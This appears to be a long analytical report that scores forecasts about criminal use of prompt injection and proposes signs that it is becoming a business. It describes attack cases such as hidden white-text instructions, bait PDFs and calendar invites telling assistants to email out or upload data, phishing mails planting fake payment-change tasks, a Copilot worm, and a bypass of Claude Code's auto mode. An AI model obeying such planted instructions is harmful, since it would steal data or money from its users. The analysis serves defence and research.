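The predicted rise probably happened. Google's scan of the web found 32% more malicious payloads in February 2026 than in November 2025. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May, to almost 1% of all the prompts it observed. Neither figure shows whether any AI system followed the injected instructions, and Google never said how large a rise it would consider significant.

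The best evidence for large-scale campaigns comes from Mandiant, whose investigators responded in March 2026 to numerous incidents connected with a hacking group called TeamPCP. The group had more than half a dozen ways of exploiting AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners. That goes well beyond planting a payload on a web page. But Mandiant describes the methods together, so it isn't clear how many victims lost anything because of an injection. Data theft is also the easiest of these crimes to hide, so this half of the forecast is unsupported but not clearly false.

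Other forecasts for 2026 were much more modest. Mallett (2026), in *Security Experts Dire Warning on AI Agents in 2026*, reported that researchers predicted hackers would target AI agents during the year, which a single failed attempt would be enough to make true.

The NCSC's warning of December 2025 was more careful. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". The agency's David C added that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. If developers build AI into most applications without prompt injection in mind, "a similar wave of breaches may follow".

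Nobody can score this forecast, because it contains an "if" and a "may" and gives no date. SQL injection took about twelve years to go from its first public description to that peak, and the same interval from 2022 would end in 2034. David C didn't make that calculation, but it shows why a 2026 without mass exploitation wouldn't be evidence against the warning.

### People who expected little to happen

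Hardly anyone seems to have published a forecast, with a date attached, that prompt injection would remain a minor problem. Such a forecast gets less attention than a warning and does little to help a security company sell its products.

Google Cloud predicted that ransomware, data theft and extortion would together remain the most financially disruptive kind of cybercrime in 2026, which implied that prompt injection would not overtake them. It has not come close. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which looked back on 2025, found that companies' most pressing problems were rarely new kinds of attack on AI. Assuming that 2026 would be similar would have been more accurate than Google's forecast of large-scale campaigns.

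The most optimistic claim came from Cat Wu of Anthropic, who said in the summer of 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on its coding agent, Claude Code. Wu was talking about auto mode, in which a second model checks each action before the agent takes it. Willison reports the evidence Anthropic published in August, in which an outside company made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode and all of them failed.

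Later that month, Rehberger announced an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. It tricked Claude Code into unpacking an archive and then running ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed planted instructions, and Willison agreed that this wasn't a classic prompt injection. So Wu was wrong about "every attack", but Rehberger's result doesn't refute the narrower claim about injection. Anthropic's own September tests are stronger evidence against that claim, because an automated attacker still got past the safeguards on some coding tasks, though the set-ups may have differed.

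A public challenge gives the optimists better support. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If the attempts had been independent and each had more than a 0.05% chance of working, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one success. But the attempts weren't independent, and most came from people with nothing to gain. As Willison warned, someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

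### The scores

| Forecast | Deadline | What would count | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr in MIT Technology Review, April 2023: a security and privacy disaster | None | Undefined | Too vague to score |
| Willison, April 2023: websites will write hidden text for AI search tools | "Very quickly" | Such text on real business sites | Right |
| NCSC, 2023: a payload in a payment reference could rob a bank customer | None | A customer who lost money this way | Too vague to score, with no public case |
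| Willison, September 2025: something expensive will happen | None | Probably a theft of millions | Hasn't happened, but can't fail without a date |
| Google Cloud, November 2025: a significant rise in attacks | End of 2026 | More attacks than in 2025, by an unstated margin | Probably right |
| Google Cloud, November 2025: large-scale data theft and sabotage | End of 2026 | Many companies harmed through injection | Not shown |
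| Google Cloud, November 2025: ransomware and extortion stay the most disruptive | End of 2026 | No other cybercrime does more financial damage | Right as far as prompt injection is concerned |
| David C, December 2025: a wave of breaches may follow | None | A wave like the one from SQL injection | Too vague to score |
| Researchers in Mallett, January 2026: hackers will target AI agents | End of 2026 | One attempt | Right, but almost impossible to get wrong |
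| Willison, January 2026: a disaster for coding agents | Early January 2027 | Serious harm that makes headlines | Hasn't happened |
| Wu, summer 2026: nearly every attack mitigated | Already true when Wu said it | No reliable attack on auto mode | Wrong, unless it covers only prompt injection |

Predicting every six months that nobody would steal a million dollars by prompt injection in the next six would have been more accurate than nearly all of these forecasts. Going by the public record, that prediction would have been right each time. However, it would give no warning of the first such theft.

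### Common errors

The forecasters' main mistake was to assume that criminals would use prompt injection because it was feasible. Google Cloud called it low-cost and high-reward, and expected this to attract attackers, but didn't compare the potential earnings with those from phishing. A demonstration shows only that an attack can work at least some of the time against one product. In July 2026, for example, Willison described a worm by Håkon Måløy that spreads between Word documents. Hidden instructions in one document make Microsoft's Copilot alter the document a user is writing and copy the instructions into it. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem and still couldn't stop the whole class of attack. None of this shows whether a criminal could make money from the worm.

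Tramèr reasoned similarly about poisoned training data, a different attack in which someone plants false material for a model to learn from. Tramèr's team had found no real cases, but MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Tramèr thought them only a matter of time because AI search gave attackers a strong economic incentive. The Economist used the same phrase two years later for Willison's expensive attack. Because the phrase sets no deadline, these forecasts remain hard to disprove however many years pass.

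People also tend to count any crime involving AI as confirmation of the forecasts. SmarterArticles concludes that attacks on agents have "become an industry", citing in part an 88,000-line hacking framework that one developer built with AI in under a week. That framework is an example of AI as a criminal's tool, not of an attack on an agent. The Binance theft could be miscounted in the same way, since the attackers used an internal AI tool only after they had broken in.

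Some cases are harder to classify. In June 2026, Willison wrote about hackers who took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The account owners were real victims, and the hackers seem to have needed only a typed request. But Meta had let the bot complete account recoveries, and it did so for people who had no right to the accounts. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection. A definition that includes typed requests from strangers would cover it, but it still wouldn't fulfil the January prediction because it involved no coding agent.

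### In the forecasters' defence

A warning about mass exploitation can be correct but years early. For example, someone who predicted mass SQL injection attacks in 1999 would have seemed wrong until 2008.

Willison's repeated misses are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of a major attack were 10% in any half-year, someone who predicted one every six months from January 2023 to January 2026 would have a 53% chance of being wrong all six times. If the chance of an attack were 50%, the chance of six misses would be less than 2%. Three years without a major attack are therefore strong evidence against a risk above 50% per half-year, but very weak evidence against a risk of 10%.

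Warnings may also have prompted the defences that kept them from coming true. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A year later, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts the ability to send information out by limiting outgoing network requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in August that the company should have called its post on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". Developers had clearly heard the warning, but they might have done as much without it.

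This defence can't explain everything, because no known thefts followed even when products stayed open to published attacks.

### Forecasts still open

The analyst firm Gartner has published the most specific long-range forecast. It predicts that by 2028 investigators will trace 25% of enterprise breaches to outsiders and malicious insiders abusing AI agents, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024).

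By June 2026, Gartner (2026) had reworded its forecast to predict that 25% of breaches would come through "agent-based attack surfaces", because of poor policy controls and badly managed machine identities (the accounts and keys that software uses). A breach made with a stolen agent key would count towards this forecast even if it involved no prompt injection.

Gartner has other forecasts pending. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted how much of companies' incident response would involve AI applications, and in April Gartner (2026) predicted how often such applications would have minor incidents. Gartner's *Predicts 2026* compares the costs of abusing different kinds of agent. Security companies have also begun publishing outlooks for 2027. *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) summarizes Kaspersky's.

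| Forecast | Due | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: large-scale data theft and sabotage through prompt injection | End of 2026 | Victims may not discover or report a theft until later |
| Willison: a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents | Early January 2027 | No threshold for the damage |
| Kaspersky, in Gibson: attacks involving AI agents become increasingly common | End of 2027 | Could include attacks that criminals carry out with agents |
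| Gartner: abuse of "task-driven" agents costs four times as much as abuse of multi-agent systems | End of 2027 | A ratio, which could come true with tiny losses |
| Gartner: 25% of breaches come through agents | 2028 | The wording has changed, and neither version requires prompt injection |
| Gartner: 50% of companies' incident response effort concerns custom-built AI applications | 2028 | An ordinary software fault in such an application could count |
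| Gartner: 25% of companies' generative AI applications have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025 | 2028 | Depends on what companies record as minor |
| David C: a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection | No date | Applies only if developers ignore the advice |

Gartner's 25% forecast would require the biggest change to come true. A quarter of the breaches in Verizon's latest annual report would be about 5,500, and of those, only the ones investigators traced to a payload would be evidence about prompt injection.

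## Signs that criminals are turning prompt injection into a business

Most of the open forecasts won't be resolved for months or years. But if criminals were building a business on prompt injection, they would probably leave evidence before the losses became large. A good early sign is visible to outsiders and hard to produce with a prank or a marketing campaign.

Few signs are early, convincing and visible to outsiders. A $10 million theft would be convincing, but it would come too late to warn anyone. A web page that asks AI assistants for a poem comes early, but it is weak evidence of criminal activity because anyone can write one. A private chat in which two thieves discuss their plans would be early and genuine evidence, but nobody else could see it.

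### Attack tools from $150 a month

The strongest recent sign is a set of advertisements on closed criminal forums. *Notes from Underground*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, describes the advertised tools, which generate prompt injections and are sold by subscription from about $150 a month. Proofpoint also published examples of four kinds of bait. Tarre (2026) reported the findings on July 30 in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*.

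| Bait | What a person sees | What the hidden text tells an AI system to do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A request for financial data | Follow further instructions, written in white on white |
| PDF file | An ordinary non-disclosure agreement | Stop everything and email all spreadsheets to a certain address |
| Calendar invitation | A meeting with an agenda | Upload data to a place the attacker controls, then delete the instructions |
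| Web advertisement | An image | Steal passwords from files on the computer |

The calendar invitation requires the least from the victim. In Proofpoint's example, it appeared in the recipient's calendar before they accepted it, so an assistant summarizing the day's meetings could read it. The PDF is less convincing because its instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint calls it debatable whether the trick would work.

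Proofpoint saw the advertisements and some of the tools' output. It reports no buyers, no victims and no test in which an AI system followed the instructions in one of the examples. It calls the methods experimental and says criminals are planning the web advertisements.

A seller can make money from such a tool even if the buyers don't. A hundred subscribers paying $150 a month would bring in $15,000 a month, whether or not any agent obeyed their injected prompts. In the earlier invented example, a scammer earned $2,000 from a million reads. At that rate, a buyer would need 75,000 reads a month to cover the subscription. A spammer could easily send that many emails, but nobody knows whether real payloads earn as much as the invented one.

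The tools also seem to do the easiest part of the work, since anyone can hide text by making it white. A tool that reported which assistants had followed the hidden instructions would be better evidence of a growing business, because buyers could use the results to improve their payloads.

Proofpoint sells protection against indirect prompt injection, so it benefits when customers worry about these tools. But it also reports that criminals' shift towards attacking AI systems has been smaller than many security leaders expected. It suspects this is because attacking people still works so well.

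### Emails written for a person and an assistant

*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, October 2026) describes phishing emails found by the security company Barracuda. One contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. A recipient who had ignored the email might go back to it if the assistant described it as urgent in a summary.

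Another email contained instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Even an assistant that can only write summaries could carry out this instruction, and the employee would then send the money, so the criminal doesn't need to find an agent that can make payments. If the trick worked, it would be business email fraud, and the company might never learn that its assistant was involved.

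These emails are better evidence than the forum advertisements because they combine the payload with a fraud that already makes money. However, Arntz doesn't say how many emails there were, mention any victims, or connect the emails to the tools Proofpoint saw. The hiding methods included invisible characters and comments in the email's code, which any attacker could copy from published research.

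### Eight signs to watch

The table lists eight signs and, for each, a level that would be strong evidence that criminals have turned prompt injection into a business. The levels are judgment calls, set high enough that a few pranks or one persistent scammer would be unlikely to reach them.

| Sign | Why it could come early | Reading in December 2026 | Level that would change the verdict | How it could mislead |
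|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tools with repeat customers and support | Criminals have to buy and learn a tool before they can steal much with it | Tools on sale, no known buyers | Leaked or seized records of 100 customers who each paid for six months | Some buyers may be researchers, or beginners who never earn anything |
| Published research techniques in planted payloads | Attackers would probably try a technique out before using it widely | No significant use on the web up to February 2026 | Three unrelated attackers using one technique for theft within three months of its publication | Researchers and pranksters copy techniques too |
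| One payload on unrelated sites, with one beneficiary | Attackers have to spread payloads before any money arrives | Ten linked sites, apparently with one operator | The same payment details on 100 sites with different owners | One person may own sites that look unrelated |
| Payloads tuned to named products | Attackers have to study a product before they can reliably rob its users | A few product names, little sign of testing | Payloads that work on a current product and change within weeks of each fix | Anyone can type a product's name |
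| Payment addresses with repeated transfers from agents | Many small payments could arrive before anyone reports a large loss | None known | 100 payments of the exact sum requested, including some that the payers trace to agents | People may pay the same sum, and scammers can pay themselves |
| Arrests or indictments | Police may catch a tool's seller before the buyers steal much | None known for theft by prompt injection | One criminal case with many victims and defendants who did different jobs | Cases take a long time, and prosecutors may charge ordinary fraud |
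| A separate line in annual breach statistics | It usually wouldn't, because the figures come out months later | None from the FBI or Verizon | 1% of the breaches in Verizon's report, or about 220 | A new category can grow just because investigators start using it |
| Insurers' claims or exclusions | An insurer may notice similar small claims from several companies | No known public figures | Paid claims from 50 companies | Insurers may exclude a risk because they can't price it |

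Customer records and payments would be more useful signs than the three based on payloads, because they would show that criminals were spending or earning money and not just making an effort. Arrests and statistics are reliable but slow to appear. A combination of signs would be more convincing than any single one, for example if a tool had many paying customers and investigators had traced victims' losses to it.

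### Customers who keep paying

A 2026 breach of the criminal chatbot WormGPT exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of about 19,000 users, according to Pogorelec. Records like these are evidence that a tool has real users. A similar leak from a seller of prompt injection tools would show how many people had paid and whether they had renewed, which advertisements and good reviews can't show.

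Without a leak, the next best evidence is how long a tool stays on sale. FraudGPT, another criminal chatbot, appeared in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, and Rapid7 still described it as a staple of the underground economy in 2026. Most of its buyers use it for routine work such as designing fake login pages and writing scam scripts. Its sellers have replaced much of the underlying technology, but customers don't seem to mind as long as it saves them time.

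The tools that Proofpoint found had no comparable history by December 2026. If the same sellers are still advertising them, updating them and answering customers' complaints in mid-2027, some buyers probably find them useful. If the advertisements disappear, the sellers may have failed to attract customers or moved to private channels.

### Copied, repeated and tailored payloads

Criminals eventually copy published tricks. White text on a white background, one of the simplest techniques, was already known in 2023, when Riedl used it on Bing. By July 2026, about three years later, a criminal tool was producing it automatically. It would be more significant if payloads aimed at theft began to use newer techniques, such as the encrypted instructions that worked on Grok.

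So far, there is little sign on the web that criminals are turning prompt injection into a business. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the people writing the injections were mostly individuals "running experiments or pranks". Google left social media for a separate study, which could find something different because an attacker can post there without building a website.

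Khodayari and colleagues found the same template on 1,018 hosts, but it instructed AI systems to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, which makes no one any money. A shared beneficiary, such as one payment link on sites with different owners, would be better evidence, because criminals would have had to break into those sites, pay their owners or post the link where anyone can post.

The FakeGit campaign shows how widely an established criminal operation can distribute fake tools. Pogorelec reports that it used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware called SmartLoader. More than 800 of them posed as AI agent skills or MCP servers so that public directories of AI tools would list them. By comparison, the operator of the fake Python page had ten repositories. FakeGit isn't evidence of industrialized prompt injection, because malware in a fake tool can infect a computer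 without any AI system following injected instructions. But a group like this already has a way to distribute prompt injection payloads if it decides they would be profitable.

Some payloads name the products they target, but the names are poor evidence of skill. SC Media reported that the hidden text on the fake DeBank site was addressed to "Bing Chat, Copilot, and LLMs". Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in 2023, so the author probably hadn't studied the product closely. Khodayari and colleagues also found a few sites that put instructions in headers called X-ChatGPT and X-OpenAI, which requires no knowledge of how OpenAI's products work.

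The most technically sophisticated of the ten payloads that Forcepoint found, according to Sewani, contained a long code meant to make Anthropic's models refuse to answer. But its author had labelled it "AI funnies" and wanted only a refusal, not money or passwords. Technical skill is therefore a weak sign of a criminal business unless the payload also has a criminal purpose. A better sign would be a payload for theft whose author rewrites it each time the vendor blocks it, because few pranksters would keep doing that work.

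### Payments that anyone can check

Zscaler published the cryptocurrency address on the fake Python page, and anyone can look up its transactions, which is an unusually direct way to check whether the page made money. Many payments of about 0.0012 ether from different wallets would be strong evidence that it did. A hundred of them would total only about $300, so this sign could appear long before any large loss.

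Showing that agents rather than people had paid would require some of the payers to share logs of what their agents had read. A scammer could also avoid the test by giving each visitor a different address.

Stripe might also be able to count how many agents paid scammers by card. The page included a Stripe checkout link, and Stripe must have some way of recognizing agents' orders, because it counted them over the Black Friday weekend. It could apply that method to links that security researchers have reported, but no such count is public.

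### Prosecutors and courts

A court has already punished someone for attempting a prompt injection, though the case did not involve theft. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, asked a Connecticut court for a default judgment. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes the instructions he hid in the motion, which told any AI model reviewing it to agree with the filing. In an August 6, 2026 ruling, the judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked Elliott's right to file documents electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026).

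This is probably the first such sanction from an American court. The case shows that an ordinary person with something to gain will try prompt injection, but one litigant acting alone is not evidence about organized crime.

Prosecutors bring large cases that involve AI. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports the indictment of three people accused of deceiving others by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. An indictment for prompt injection would instead have to describe text that deceived an AI system. A case showing industrialized exploitation would also identify who wrote the payloads, who spread them and who moved the money.

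The absence of indictments could be misleading if the law doesn't cover prompt injection. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may not cover the indirect form. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a computer with a gate that is either up or down. On that view, a person breaks the law by entering an area closed to them. Someone who plants a payload on their own web page never enters the victim's computer. The agent reads the page and uses only the access its owner gave it.

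Another part of the statute covers people who knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" that causes damage. Khanna doubts that it clearly applies to ordinary sentences that an agent retrieved on its own. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Khanna cites, considers SQL injection illegal, and a court might treat prompt injection the same way.

Prosecutors also have fraud laws that don't depend on unauthorized access, so the gap in the statute alone would be unlikely to protect a thief who took money from a company's AI agent. The gap is more likely to affect which charge prosecutors file. Someone who searched court records for "prompt injection" could miss a case filed as wire fraud.

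### Statistics and insurance

The FBI and Verizon have no separate category for prompt injection. Even if the FBI added a category now, its figures for 2026 probably wouldn't appear until 2027. A new category would be most useful for confirming what signs that appear sooner had already suggested.

Insurers could learn sooner, because a company that claims for a theft has to explain what happened, and an insurer with many customers might see the same payload in several claims. But there is no known public count of prompt injection claims. A policy that excluded prompt injection would be harder to interpret than a paid claim. It could mean that claims were rising, or that there had been hardly any, since insurers sometimes refuse to cover a risk when they have no past losses to base a price on.

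### Forum talk and security companies' percentages

The most widely available figures are among the least informative. For example, Bitsight reported a 67% rise in forum mentions, but that figure covered AI agents and MCP as well as prompt injection.

Forum talk also follows news and fashion more closely than crime. In the same study, mentions of phishing fell by 8.5% and those of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar chatbots by 8.7%. The drop in phishing mentions doesn't show that phishing was dying out, because criminals have little need to discuss a method that everyone already knows how to use. A new method can produce hundreds of posts from people who never try it.

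Searches of criminal forums also pick up irrelevant material, so a count of raw mentions includes more than criminal activity. Bitsight's *AI Man-in-the-Middle* acknowledges that signals about AI are noisy. A search for a related attack returned some clearly irrelevant results, and such searches can turn up legitimate AI research alongside real criminal activity.

The percentage increases that security companies report depend on what each company looks for. Suppose a company detects 1,000 payloads in April, then adds a rule for invisible characters and detects 2,000 in May. It could truthfully announce a 100% increase even if attackers had done nothing new. Detections can also rise because the company gained customers or more of its customers started using AI assistants.

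Counts of techniques are no better, because one person can use many techniques at once, as in the military-glasses advertisement. Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for building payloads in the attacks it found on the web, which is useful for someone designing a filter.

A security company's figures would be much more useful if it published the number of cases as well as the percentage, used the same detection rules throughout the period, and separated theft from jokes. It would also help to report how often an AI system followed the injected instructions. Barracuda, for example, could report how many of the emails it scanned contained instructions to change a supplier's payment details, and repeat the count with the same rule six months later.
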